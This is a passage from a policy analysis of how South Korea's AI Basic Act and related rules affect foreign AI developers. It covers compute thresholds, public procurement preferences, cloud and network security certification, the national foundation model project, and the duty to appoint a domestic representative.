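Min argued in 2025 that very few models would ever meet the threshold. The ministry has said that none did, which supports Min's criticism. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is ten times lower and covers far more models. Epoch AI had counted about 30 above it by mid-2025.

CCIA raises the more serious objection, that compute is a poor measure of danger. Distillation and longer thinking time make it an even worse one. ITIF also objects to the threshold, arguing that such rules create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

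There are still good reasons to set the threshold high. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, so they can plan for the duties. They can measure a model's abilities only later. The threshold also matches California's and New York's, so foreign developers don't have to classify their models differently for Korea. A high threshold also leaves fewer results to review, and a ministry with a small safety budget can examine five sets much more carefully than fifty.

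Industrial policy suggests the same. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls for Korea to slow down (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). Bae said that slowing down is completely different for a country that is catching up than adjusting its pace is for a leading country, but also wanted brakes that work. A threshold of 10^25 would still have excluded A.X K1, but the model's successors could have reached that threshold much sooner.

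More models will also pass a fixed threshold as training runs grow. If the compute used to train Korean models quadrupled every year from A.X K1's level, it would reach 10^26 in a little under three years. Min's "ever" therefore looks too strong for the compute condition. The vaguer conditions are a greater weakness, because they let the ministry decide that a model is not covered however much compute its developer used. The ministry could largely solve this by publishing which models it considers covered and why.

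### Kim Sung-won's bill

A bill in the Assembly would give the government a legal basis to designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and other members introduced it on 3 August 2026, according to 안. Its sponsors say powerful new models have made such threats real, and they want to better protect the public and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

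They also argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and lacks proper safety management for high-risk models, but Article 32 already requires risk management for some of these models. The bill would still fill a gap, because the government could designate a dangerous model that took only 10^24 operations to train. The EU already combines a compute threshold with individual designation. The European Commission can classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it.

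The effect on foreign developers would depend mostly on what "manage" involves. A duty to share test results would add little to Article 32, while a power to restrict access could keep a model out of Korea. Designation would work much better for a model that a company runs on its own servers than for one whose weights people have already downloaded. Because most of the strongest models are American or Chinese, the government would need published criteria and a right of appeal to show that it was designating models for their dangers rather than their origin.

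## July 2026: selling foreign AI to public bodies

An amendment to the AI Basic Act has required Korean public bodies since 21 July 2026 to consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. The duty appears to cover foreign AI as well as Korean. But foreign developers selling to public bodies must also satisfy security rules that predate the Act, and they compete with models that the government is paying Korean companies to build. The action plan of the presidential AI committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) lists both spreading AI through the public sector and securing AI models among its twelve priorities. These aims can conflict when the best available model is American.

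### The July amendments

The National Assembly passed the amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect, and the government promulgated them on 20 January 2026. Some parts applied two days later. The parts that needed a decree could not apply until six months after promulgation, as DigitalToday explains. The government approved that decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026).

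Some foreign pages date the whole Act to July, probably because of its staggered start. Korean coverage can give the same impression. 뉴스토마토's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026), published on the day, describes the labelling and high-impact duties as coming fully into force, although both had applied since January.

Most of the new rules promote the Korean industry. They let universities, companies and non-profit bodies set up AI research institutes, alone or together, and they open a state venture fund to AI start-ups. National and local government can also pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have trouble using or affording them. In the May draft of the decree, this group included disabled people, those over 65, job seekers, women returning to work and farmers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. Published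 summaries mention no restriction to Korean services, so a city could perhaps pay for job seekers' ChatGPT subscriptions.

### A duty to consider AI first

Article 16(3) requires a public body that buys a product or commissions a service to give priority consideration to AI products and services. A county office that needs its tourist brochures translated, for example, should consider AI translation before it hires an agency.

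A public body can still choose not to use AI, because the duty is only to consider it. The Act sets no fine for ignoring the duty, and a rejected vendor would struggle to prove that nobody had considered its product. The amendment therefore gives officials who already want AI a legal argument for buying it, but puts little pressure on those who don't.

The Act also protects officials who buy or use AI. If the product causes their institution a loss, they do not have to compensate it unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. For example, if an official buys a chatbot that misstates the conditions for a farm subsidy and the county has to make extra payments, the official does not owe the county that money unless that exception applies. A farmer who lost out could still make a claim against the county, and the county could still make one against the vendor.

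This protection may change less than it seems to, since Korea's general law on officials who handle public money already limits most of their liability to cases of intent or gross negligence. Its main value is probably to reassure officials. It may not protect an official who skips a compulsory security check, which is where a foreign vendor would most need it, because skipping the check could well be gross negligence.

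### Proof that a product is AI

Sellers need to show that their product qualifies. According to Shin & Kim, the May draft covered products that the statutory AI industry association confirms as using AI, plus any that the ministry adds by notice. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards and testing body, helps with the technical review. 뉴스토마토 reports that the science minister confirms the products. The associations presumably carry out the checks.

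A confirmed product has had several advantages in public purchasing since August 2026:

| Type of purchase | Advantage for a confirmed product |
|---|---|
| Multiple-supplier contracts, where agencies choose from a catalogue of pre-agreed products | Easier entry requirements |
| Fixed-sum contracts | Extra points when the buyer checks whether the bidder is qualified |
| Unit-price contracts for software | No need to show earlier deliveries |
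| Designation as an innovative AI or software product | The confirmation counts as technical evidence |

The waiver for earlier deliveries could help a foreign developer that is new to the Korean public sector and so has none to show. But the scheme's visible beneficiaries so far are Korean. In September, ZDNet Korea reported that the start-up 42Maru had obtained confirmation for a small language model, LLM42 v.1.1, and a search product, RAG42 v.1.3.

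The version numbers may cause difficulty for vendors of foreign chatbots, which change often, sometimes without the customer doing anything. If a confirmation covers only the version the association examined, a vendor that replaces its model every few months will need a new confirmation each time, while a company that installs a fixed product on an agency's servers will not.

The same problem arises after the sale. Another ZDNet Korea article from September warns companies not to focus only on confirmation and bidding. Data and models keep changing after delivery, so it advises companies to specify in the contract who is responsible for updates, maintaining performance and security incidents.

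### Do foreign products qualify equally?

On paper, foreign AI products qualify. The test in Shin & Kim's summary is whether a product uses AI, with no condition on where the vendor comes from or who trained the model. Korea has also joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which restricts discrimination against suppliers from other member countries. A general rule that ministries must buy Korean AI could be challenged, although the agreement has security exceptions and does not cover every purchase.

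Outside the Act, the preference for Korean products is explicit. A portal called Konavi, launched in July 2026, shows public buyers commercial AI and software from Korean companies, with examples of agencies that use it. 한 (2026), in *공공 발주 돕는 AI·SW 포털 '코나비' 첫선…국산 솔루션 한눈에*, reports that one aim is to break the habit of buying foreign products. The portal makes Korean products easier for officials to find, though it doesn't stop foreign providers from selling to public bodies.

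Korean vendors believe that the habit still works against them. 강 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 국산 SW 육성과 공공 발주의 엇박자…“공정 경쟁 환경 제공해야* describes complaints that public buyers favour foreign software and ignore the government's advice to buy software separately from the rest of a project, which would let products compete directly. One disputed tender was to upgrade K-Edufine, the schools' finance system. The complaints concern ordinary software, which foreign companies have long supplied to government offices. They may not apply to AI services, which most agencies are buying for the first time.

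Slow purchasing hurts both groups. At a National Assembly debate on 10 August 2026, Kim Woo-je, a professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, described how long public bodies take to adopt new technology. 최 (2026), in *기획부터 본사업까지 4년…낡은 조달 혁신 없인 '공공 AX' 성공없다*, reports that getting from the first plan to the main project can take up to four years, and that there are calls for fast tracks. An agency that specifies a particular model at the start will receive a product several generations out of date. Foreign developers probably lose more from this, since their main selling point is usually having the newest model.

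### The preference for assessed products

For high-impact AI, Article 35's priority for products with an impact assessment also applies. Suppose two companies offer software that checks claims for housing benefit, and only the Korean company has done an assessment. The agency should consider the Korean product first, even if the foreign one is slightly more accurate.

The foreign company can remove this disadvantage fairly easily if it already has a European assessment to draw on. Article 35 does not require a good result, so an assessment that finds serious risks and proposes weak remedies still counts. An agency that takes the preference seriously would ask to read the assessment before giving it any weight.

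The two preferences can also conflict. Article 16(3) favours AI over a conventional product, and Article 35 favours assessed AI over unassessed AI, but neither covers the case where the only AI on offer is high-impact and unassessed. Both articles require an agency only to consider the preferred product, so the agency could reasonably keep its human caseworkers.

### Cloud certification

Public bodies that use a commercial cloud generally need one certified under the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), which the Korea Internet & Security Agency runs for the science ministry. For years the programme effectively kept out the big American clouds, mainly because it required hardware for public bodies to be physically separate from that of private customers, whereas global clouds save money by sharing hardware among customers.

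In January 2023 the ministry divided the certificate into three tiers and relaxed the separation rule for the lowest:

| Tier | Government systems it covers | Separation from private customers | Large American clouds with a certificate by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Published data, no personal information | By software | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
| Middle | Unpublished working documents | Physical | None |
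| High | Sensitive information and agencies' internal operations | Physical | None |

Microsoft obtained low-tier certification in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed in the first half of 2025. The certificates last five years. All tiers require the provider to keep the system and its data in Korea, so a chatbot run entirely from a data centre in Virginia fails even the low tier.

CSAP certifies cloud infrastructure and finished online services separately, so a cloud's certificate does not automatically cover the software that runs on it. A foreign developer that hosts its model in Microsoft's Korean data centre may still need a certificate for the chatbot that officials would use.

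The American government has long treated CSAP as a trade barrier. The low tier met part of that objection, but it covers systems that handle published data, the part of the market that matters least for AI. Officials can already find that data with an ordinary search engine. They would gain more from a model that could read their unpublished drafts, which belong in the middle tier.

A fire at the state data centre in Daejeon may have strengthened the case for using commercial clouds. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were moving it. All 709 government systems there stopped, and full recovery took 95 days. The president ordered the AI committee to redesign how the state manages its information systems, and the committee's February 2026 plan sets out the direction for that redesign. If more systems move to commercial clouds, the certificate will determine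 which companies can host them.

### The intelligence service's network rules

The other obstacle is network separation. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) has long required public bodies to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, much as the financial regulators do with banks. Many officials work with two computers, or with two separate environments on one computer. An AI service on the internet cannot access documents on the internal network.

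The NIS is replacing this uniform rule with the National Network Security Framework, usually shortened to N2SF. It published the first full version of the guideline in September 2025. Under the framework, an agency sorts its information and systems into three grades and then chooses protections to match:

- Classified information includes state secrets and material on defence, diplomacy or criminal investigations.
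- Sensitive information is other unpublished material that could harm people or the state if it leaked.
- Open information is everything else.

The framework includes a template for using generative AI at work. Officials can use an outside AI service from a work computer but can send it only open information, and the agency needs controls to block anything else. This is an improvement for foreign vendors, since the old rule kept their services off internal networks completely.

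The change will take time because an agency has to grade its information before it can relax the old separation. In 2026, bodies that had not finished grading were still working under it. Officials have a reason to grade cautiously, because they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for making a chatbot unavailable. The agency also normally has to submit a new system for a security review before it goes live, which gives the NIS a say over individual purchases.

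CSAP certifies a supplier's cloud, while N2SF governs an agency's network. The two overlap only partly, so a vendor can pass CSAP and still lose the sale because the agency's network is not ready.

### A ministry that wants a foreign chatbot

Whether a ministry can let 500 staff use an American company's chatbot depends on what the staff plan to do with it.

| Task | Likely grade | Can the ministry use the American service? |
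|---|---|---|
| Translating published guides | Open | Yes, from a certified cloud in Korea |
| Summarising a draft policy | Sensitive | Not on a low-tier cloud |
| Sorting letters from citizens | Sensitive, with personal data | Not on a low-tier cloud; privacy law applies too |
| Preparing for trade talks | Classified | No |

The ministry would probably start with the guides. It would ask the vendor for a version hosted in Korea, check the certificates for both the cloud and the chatbot, and submit its plan for the security review. It would also need a filter to stop staff from pasting in unpublished text, since officials who use the tool to translate published guides may also try it on confidential memos.

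For the letters, the ministry also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. On 30 July, the privacy commission announced guidelines for public bodies that adopt AI (PIPC, 2026). The guidelines explain practical measures for protecting personal data, but following them would not raise the tier of the vendor's cloud.

The AI Basic Act becomes relevant late in this process and requires little. The ministry has no operator duties while only its own staff use the chatbot, but it probably becomes a deployer if it puts the chatbot on its website to answer the public's questions. Using the model to decide who gets a grant would probably make the system high-impact.

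The ministry can also use a foreign model for the draft policy by having a Korean contractor install an open-weight model on the government's own servers, where no text leaves the internal network. The foreign developer may earn nothing from this. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which creates a political difficulty even if the software never connects to China. Several Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek's chatbot on their computers in February 2025.

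### Chae Hyun-il's bill

On the day the July amendments took effect, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and eleven other members introduced a bill on the security of AI in public bodies. The bill would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, control the AI's access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data.

Much of this already happens under NIS rules. The bill would mainly write it into the AI Basic Act, so that an agency could no longer treat a small trial or a staff subscription as too informal to need a review. The duty to control access would matter most for AI agents, which can open files and send messages as well as answer questions. For example, an agent that sorts a ministry's email needs permission to read the inbox but not to delete the archive.

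The effect on foreign vendors depends on whether the new review replaces an existing one. A single review with published criteria would be an improvement, because vendors could prepare for it. If the new review is a third check in addition to CSAP and the NIS review, it would add months to a purchasing process that can already take years. The government could avoid this delay by accepting a passed NIS review as proof of compliance.

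### What public bodies use now

The government has built a shared AI platform on its internal network so that agencies do not each have to buy their own. It opened as a pilot in November 2025 with AI services from Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud. All central and local officials can now try recent models on it through a chat service called the On-AI Lab.

In July 2026 the government added a legal assistant that answers officials' questions about statutes and case law. Shin & Kim report that officials built it in about a month without specialist developers, because the platform already had a search system for legal texts. It uses models from the national project described below, among others. Officials may treat its answers only as material for review, which is sensible because the answers can get a statute wrong.

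The platform gives Korean developers a lasting advantage. Once officials can use a chatbot alongside their internal documents at no cost to their agency, a foreign service that can access only open information has to be much better to justify a separate contract.

Some public bodies pay for foreign AI services. Seoul's city government, for instance, has covered staff subscriptions to ChatGPT and similar tools. These purchases are small and are for work that involves no confidential data. The science ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in October 2025 on cooperation in AI and data centres, but the memorandum did not commit the government to buying OpenAI's models.

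By the end of 2026, the government plans to launch a much larger programme for the public, a free national chatbot service called "AI for Everyone". Kim and Han (2026) report in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* that it is aimed at the 21 million people who use free AI chatbots and should eventually handle tasks from issuing certificates to applying for welfare. The government will help participating companies with computing costs. In return, at least 80 percent of the AI models they use must be Korean.

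The remaining 20 percent leaves some room for foreign developers, but how much depends on what the government counts. If it counts requests, a company could send routine questions to a Korean model and the hardest fifth to Claude or Gemini. If it counts models in the product, a company with four Korean models could add one foreign model and send it most of the requests. Counting models would defeat the purpose, so the government would presumably choose something closer to counting requests.

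The programme competes directly with ChatGPT's free version. If people like the Korean service enough to switch, it will threaten OpenAI's business in Korea more than any duty in the AI Basic Act does.

### The national foundation model project

The Korean models are supposed to come largely from the national foundation model project. The ministry started the project in August 2025 with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and the AI subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. It gives the teams computing power and data, and drops weaker teams at regular evaluations. The original target was a model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the leading foreign models.

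The first evaluation, in January 2026, showed how hard it is to define a Korean model. Naver had used an image-processing component with weights trained by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry decided that Naver's model did not meet the requirement to be independently developed and removed the team. It also removed NCSoft's team. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage continued, and the ministry later added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

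The strict definition makes sense if the aim is to be able to build every part of a model without foreign help, but less so if the aim is to keep services running. Once a company has downloaded open weights, no foreign government can easily take them back, so Naver's borrowed component posed little risk to a future user in a Korean ministry.

Scale is the harder problem. SK Telecom's A.X K1, an early product of the project, took far less computing power to train than the leading American models. Training methods can make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Even Ha Jung-woo, a supporter of the project who became standing vice-chairman of the presidential AI committee in August 2026, said at his first press conference that it needed a review of whether it was still viable and how it could narrow the gap. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*,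 adds that people are asking how the government evaluates the models and what it will do with the winners.

In November the committee created a task force to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips, develop three services with them and deploy them at five or more public or industrial sites (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Testing the chips is important because a Korean model that runs only on Nvidia hardware still depends on the United States.

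### Data for Korean developers

An amendment passed in October 2026 should help the project with data. It requires organisations that create AI training data in government-funded projects to link the data to AI Hub, a public website for such data, or provide it there. It also creates a legal basis for One-Window, a service where developers can look up which public or private organisation holds the data they need. Newspim, a Korean news agency, reported the change on 13 October.

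Foreign developers will probably gain less from the amendment than Korean ones. AI Hub has generally limited its downloads to Korean nationals and required approval before anyone takes data abroad. A developer with a Korean subsidiary might get access to medical or legal texts in Korean, but would have trouble using them to train a model outside the country. A foreign company that wins a government contract that includes building a training dataset should also expect to be required to hand the dataset over for its competitors to use.

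### The export control on Mythos 5

The strongest evidence for the Korean project was the export control that the United States placed in June 2026 on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models. In August, Ha cited the control as a reason for Korea to keep the ability to build frontier models, and warned that such controls could return at any time. Ha also thought that unequal access to the best models could turn into a gap between countries' capabilities.

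Ha formerly ran an AI research centre at Naver Cloud and could be expected to support Korean models, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. Until June, a ministry worried about a foreign supplier could negotiate notice periods, penalties and a fixed model version. Those terms do not help if the supplier's own government forbids the service. The ministry would need either a model it can run itself or a second supplier that the same government cannot block.

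The episode supports a narrower policy than replacing foreign AI everywhere, because the control applied to a single, especially capable model. A ministry that translates guides with an older American model would lose some convenience if Washington cut it off, and could move to a Korean model within weeks. Losing access would be much more serious for a benefits system that could not work without one foreign model. If the government needs the strongest AI, for instance to find flaws in its own networks before attackers do, a Korean model that is a year behind is only a partial substitute.

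### The case for buying the best model

The opposing argument is that public bodies should be free to buy whatever works best for the people they serve. If a foreign model makes fewer mistakes in explaining disability benefits, choosing a Korean one means that some people get wrong advice for the sake of industrial policy. The government can instead support Korean developers with research grants, where the cost is visible.

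Weak official tools can also make security worse. Koreans, including officials, overwhelmingly choose foreign chatbots for personal use. If the approved assistant is clearly inferior, some officials will photograph documents and upload them to private accounts, which no certificate or network rule covers.

This argument is most convincing for open information, where the security objection is weak, foreign services can already meet the rules, and the AI Basic Act doesn't favour Korean products. For sensitive documents, the comparison with ChatGPT or Claude has little practical relevance, because public bodies can't normally send such documents to those services. They can choose between a Korean model and a foreign open-weight model, both running on government servers, and a Korean model has a much better chance against the open-weight model.

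Agencies could test this with their own work. A ministry could take a hundred questions from its files, replace any confidential details, give the same questions to several models, and have staff mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If it also requires the contractor to make the models interchangeable, it can buy the best one now and keep a tested Korean model ready in case the US government imposes another control.

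## August 2026: the duty to appoint a representative in Korea

Article 36 of the AI Basic Act requires larger foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative, a person or company in Korea that deals with the science ministry on their behalf. The duty exists because some foreign developers have nobody in Korea with the authority to answer the ministry's questions. It has applied since 22 January 2026, but by 7 August only Anthropic had completed the process, according to ZDNet Korea, and the ministry was preparing to press the others.

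### The four tests

Article 36 covers AI business operators that have no address or place of business in Korea and that meet the criteria in Article 29 of the decree. There are four tests, and a company needs a representative if it meets any one of them, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*:

1. Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
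2. Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
3. It had an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
4. The ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation.

Suppose a Finnish company has a free app that turns selfies into cartoons and earns money from advertising. In 2025 it took in 8 billion won worldwide, all from the app. Its daily users in Korea averaged 800,000 in October, 1 million in November and 1.3 million in December. The average over the 92 days is:

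(31 × 0.8 + 30 × 1.0 + 31 × 1.3) ÷ 92 = 1.03 million

| Test | Threshold | Finnish company | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1 trillion won | 8 billion won | No |
| AI-service revenue | 10 billion won | 8 billion won | No |
| Average daily users in Korea | 1 million | 1.03 million | Yes |
| Past fine for ignoring an order | One | None | No |

The company needs a representative in 2026, although it earns less than many Korean start-ups. If the app's daily users had fallen from three million in the spring to 400,000 by October, the company would not have met the test.

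The user test is harder to apply to a developer whose model runs inside someone else's product. If a Korean messaging app builds in a foreign model, the people who chat with the model are probably the app's users, not the developer's. But a developer with such a large customer would usually meet one of the revenue tests anyway.

The fourth test changed before the decree took effect. In the November 2025 draft, any company that the Ministry of Science and ICT had asked for data because of an incident involving the company's AI had to appoint a representative. The final test applies only to companies that have been fined, so a small foreign app that causes serious harm doesn't have to appoint one as long as it obeys the ministry's orders. If it ignores them, it does, but a company that has ignored one order may well ignore this duty too.

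### Worldwide or Korean sales?

The revenue tests almost certainly count worldwide sales. The decree limits the user test to people in Korea but puts no such limit on revenue. Asia Business Daily described the 1 trillion won in the draft as the headquarters' sales, and the International Trade Administration calls it "total revenue". The privacy law has a similar pair of tests, one based on "total sales" and the other on "domestic data subjects", according to the English version in Prighter's *Scope of Those to Be Designated as Domestic Agents*.

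There is less evidence on the second test, because Asia Business Daily mentions the headquarters only in connection with total revenue. But the two tests have parallel wording, and the decree would probably specify Korean sales if the second test were based on them.

This makes the duty much wider than it looks. A company can reach $6.6 million in worldwide AI sales with a few dozen employees, so Min's claim that the thresholds exempt all but the biggest global companies is right for the 1 trillion won threshold but not for this one. The small Canadian image generator with a few hundred Korean users would need a representative once it sold that much, even if almost all its customers lived in North America. Under the first test, a large foreign retailer with no Korean office could need a representative because of a single chatbot that Koreans can use, since its sales of shoes and furniture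 count too.

The best-known developers exceed the annual threshold for AI revenue whether it counts worldwide or only Korean sales. Mobile Index estimates that Korean card payments to Anthropic in October 2026 alone were more than ten times the threshold, and that payments to OpenAI that month were seven times the threshold.

Companies near a threshold also have to consider exchange rates, because the decree converts foreign revenue into won at the previous year's average rate. Sales of $680 million are below 1 trillion won at 1,450 won to the dollar but above it at 1,500. As 이 points out, a company could therefore become subject to the duty without selling more.

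### Three tasks

The representative is responsible for submitting the results of the safety measures that Article 32 requires for high-performance AI, and for asking the ministry to confirm whether a product is high-impact. The representative also helps the company carry out its Article 34 duties for high-impact AI, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

This list omits investigations under Article 40 and the notices and labels under Article 31, which are the main duties for most consumer chatbots. Choi and colleagues describe the representative as the local contact for government inquiries and data requests, and the ministry will probably use it that way, but the tasks that 이 lists are narrower. The Finnish company's cartoon app is neither high-impact nor high-performance, so its representative might never have a formal task.

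If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the breach counts as the foreign company's own under Article 36(3). For example, if a Korean law firm forgets to submit an American developer's safety results, the developer has violated Article 32, even if its headquarters finished the work on time. Foreign companies therefore have good reason to choose a representative they can supervise.

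### Choosing and registering a representative

The representative can be an individual or a company, including a law firm, but must have an address or place of business in Korea. Korean nationality is not required. According to material from the ministry's support desk that 이 cites, the representative must know Korean well enough to communicate with users and give regulators accurate documents.

The foreign company sends the ministry an official letter with the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and must publish the same details on its website. A company with several representatives must list them all. If a representative changes, the company must correct its filing without delay.

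In the spring of 2026, the DigitalToday reporter Son found that Anthropic had named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, as its representative and published the contact details. The individual it designated is a legal executive at its headquarters. This should give the ministry access to someone with authority, though Korean users will also need someone who can answer them in Korean.

### A flat fine

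The decree sets the fine for failing to appoint a representative at 20 million won (about $13,000), whether it is the company's first violation or its third.

이 considers this strict because fines under Korean law usually start lower and rise with each violation, while here even the first is two-thirds of the Act's maximum of 30 million won. But the fine also stays the same for a company that keeps refusing to appoint a representative. It equals 0.2 percent of the AI-revenue threshold and 0.002 percent of 1 trillion won. For a small company that has to hire a law firm as its representative, paying the fine might be cheaper.

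It is less clear whether the fine applies to a company that appoints a representative but does not tell the ministry. Choi and colleagues say the fine covers failing to appoint "or report" one, but 이 mentions only failing to appoint one.

### Who had filed by August

Anthropic was the only foreign company that had registered a representative when Son reported on the filings in the spring, and it was still the only one on 7 August. Google had submitted its application and was correcting it, while OpenAI and others had not finished the process, according to ZDNet Korea.

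The ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late, explain the purpose of the scheme and urge them to file soon. By early December it did not appear to have published a newer count, and there were no reports that the meeting had taken place.

OpenAI does not seem to dispute the duty and has said it will comply. A ministry official told Son that the duty applies to the company.

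### Does a Korean subsidiary remove the duty?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all have companies in Korea, but under the ministry's reading of Article 36 they may still need to appoint a representative. An official told ZDNet Korea that the duty depends on who actually runs the service. If a foreign headquarters runs it, the company needs a representative even if it has a Korean subsidiary, because the scheme is meant to connect the headquarters with the government.

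The test in Article 36 is whether the AI business operator has an address or place of business in Korea. The article does not mention who runs the service. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so if the American parent provides the chatbot to Koreans, the parent is the operator and the office in Seoul belongs to a different company. The ministry's view therefore fits the wording fairly well, although the ministry bases it on the purpose of the scheme.

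Korean privacy law suggests the same reading. Its English text, as given in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*, also refers to companies with "no address or place of business" in Korea, but the privacy commission applies the law to companies with Korean subsidiaries.

A company could reply that "place of business" is broader than a registered address. If staff in Seoul negotiate and sign contracts in the parent's name, the parent arguably does business from that office. The International Trade Administration also describes the duty as particularly relevant to companies "without a local entity", although its advice about who should check the rule does not mean that other companies are exempt. The argument could also hurt the parent, because claiming a place of business in Korea makes it easier for the ministry to inspect that office and might prompt the tax authorities to examine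 it.

The answer for a company that meets one of the four tests therefore depends on how it has organised its Korean business:

| Who provides the service to Koreans | Presence in Korea | Does it need a representative? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign headquarters | None | Yes |
| Foreign headquarters | A subsidiary that handles marketing and sales support | Very probably |
| Foreign headquarters | A branch that is legally part of the same company | Probably not |
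| Korean subsidiary | Its own office | No |

In the last case, the subsidiary is the operator and has all the other duties under the Act. A foreign developer could avoid Article 36 by moving its Korean contracts to its subsidiary, but this would be far more work than filing a name and address.

### The stricter rule in privacy law

Korea created its first domestic representative scheme in September 2018 to make foreign internet companies take more responsibility for protecting Korean users. Lawmakers soon suspected companies of avoiding it. In 2021 Kim Young-sik of the People Power Party proposed amending the privacy law, and the press called his proposal the "Google Agent Act", as Kang reported in *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'*. Kim wanted to stop Google and Apple from using shell companies as their representatives.

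Since 2 October 2025, the privacy law has required a foreign company that has set up a Korean subsidiary to name that subsidiary as its representative. According to Asia Business Daily, the headquarters must also supervise the subsidiary's work in that role, and the commission can fine companies that fail to do either. Companies had six months to make the change.

The privacy commission checked foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries shortly before the rule took effect. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, the carmaker BYD and Oracle had already named their subsidiaries. Sixteen others, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Roborock and Shein, had named a law firm or another separate company, and the commission advised them to name their subsidiaries instead. OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline, and the commission confirmed that OpenAI had appointed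 a representative.

| | AI Basic Act | Personal Information Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue tests | 1 trillion won in total, or 10 billion won from AI services | 1 trillion won in total |
| Test based on people in Korea | 1 million daily users | Personal data on 1 million people |
| Who can be the representative | Anyone with a Korean address or place of business | The company's own Korean subsidiary, if it has one |
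| Main tasks | Safety results, high-impact confirmation, help with high-impact duties | Privacy officer's work, notices of data leaks, handing documents to the commission |
| How the company registers | Files with the ministry and publishes the details | States the details in its privacy policy |

The privacy law gives the regulator a more useful representative, because the representative must hand over documents. It also makes it harder for a company to use a law firm simply to receive letters. But a subsidiary that sells subscriptions in Seoul may know as little about a model's training as an outside lawyer does, which is a good reason to require the headquarters to supervise it.

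OpenAI could probably name the same subsidiary under both laws, so finding a suitable representative is unlikely to have delayed the company.

### Why are companies late?

Industry sources told ZDNet Korea that foreign companies already had working contacts with the ministry. The main ones had discussed the Act with it since before January and joined talks on improving the law, so they did not see the filing as urgent. OpenAI's contacts with the government go well beyond what a representative would provide. It signed a memorandum with the ministry in October 2025 and, in June 2026, another with the Korean AI Safety Institute on the safety of frontier AI and of AI in high-risk fields, according to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026).

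Good contacts may explain why neither side treated the filing as an emergency, but they don't replace the filing. The public can't see who OpenAI's contacts are, and a smaller developer has no executives who meet a vice minister. The ministry argues that regulators and users should be able to confirm officially whom to contact in Korea.

The ministry official who spoke to Son gave a different explanation, saying that companies were still working out details such as the representative's authority. The official said they worried less about the fine than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. This is plausible, because a company has to decide who may speak for it and accept responsibility for that person's mistakes. A Korean customer might also cite the appointment in a lawsuit as evidence that the company accepts Korean jurisdiction.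 But OpenAI had already accepted similar consequences under the privacy law, and Anthropic settled these questions by the spring.

Some in the industry think companies are waiting to appoint a representative because the rules may change. A bill introduced in May would give priority to Korean subsidiaries, so a company that hires a law firm now might have to replace it later. A company with a Korean subsidiary can avoid that risk by naming the subsidiary, as Anthropic did. Besides, the duty had already applied for about four months when the bill appeared.

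The most convincing explanation is probably the lack of an enforced deadline. The privacy commission inspected companies, told sixteen of them what to change, and could fine them after a set date. OpenAI complied a day before that date. The science ministry has not said when its grace period will end, and the eventual fine is small. A legal department with both tasks would naturally do the privacy filing first.

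Foreign game companies have a better record under a separate scheme, which has been in force for about a year. All 81 companies it covered in 2026 had appointed a representative by October, according to *해외 게임사 국내대리인 제도 '구멍'…시정 요청 업체 86%는 대상 밖* (곽, 2026). The authorities for that scheme work from a list of companies that must appoint one. The science ministry does not appear to have published such a list for AI, and a foreign start-up that meets the AI-revenue test may not know that it needs a representative.

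### Cho In-cheol's bill

Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other members introduced the bill in May 2026. It would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to choose that subsidiary as their representative ahead of other candidates, report any change, name a person in charge and make sure the ministry can always reach them.

Anthropic has already named its subsidiary and an individual, so it would have little to change. The bill would matter more to companies that prefer to use a law firm. It would also strengthen the ministry's view on subsidiaries, since a rule on which subsidiary to name makes sense only if a company with a subsidiary can still need a representative. The Assembly could remove the remaining doubt by saying so directly in Article 36.

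Companies already have to correct their filings without delay, but putting the duty to report changes in the Act would give it a firmer legal basis. The duty matters because a register of representatives is less useful when many of its telephone numbers are out of date.

According to ZDNet Korea, the bill concentrates on who the representative is and how the ministry can reach them. The larger weakness is that the representative's duties are too limited. If the Assembly wants someone in Korea who can answer for a chatbot's missing labels, it should add Article 31 to the representative's tasks, along with a duty, like the one in the privacy law, to hand over documents.

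### The study of the scheme

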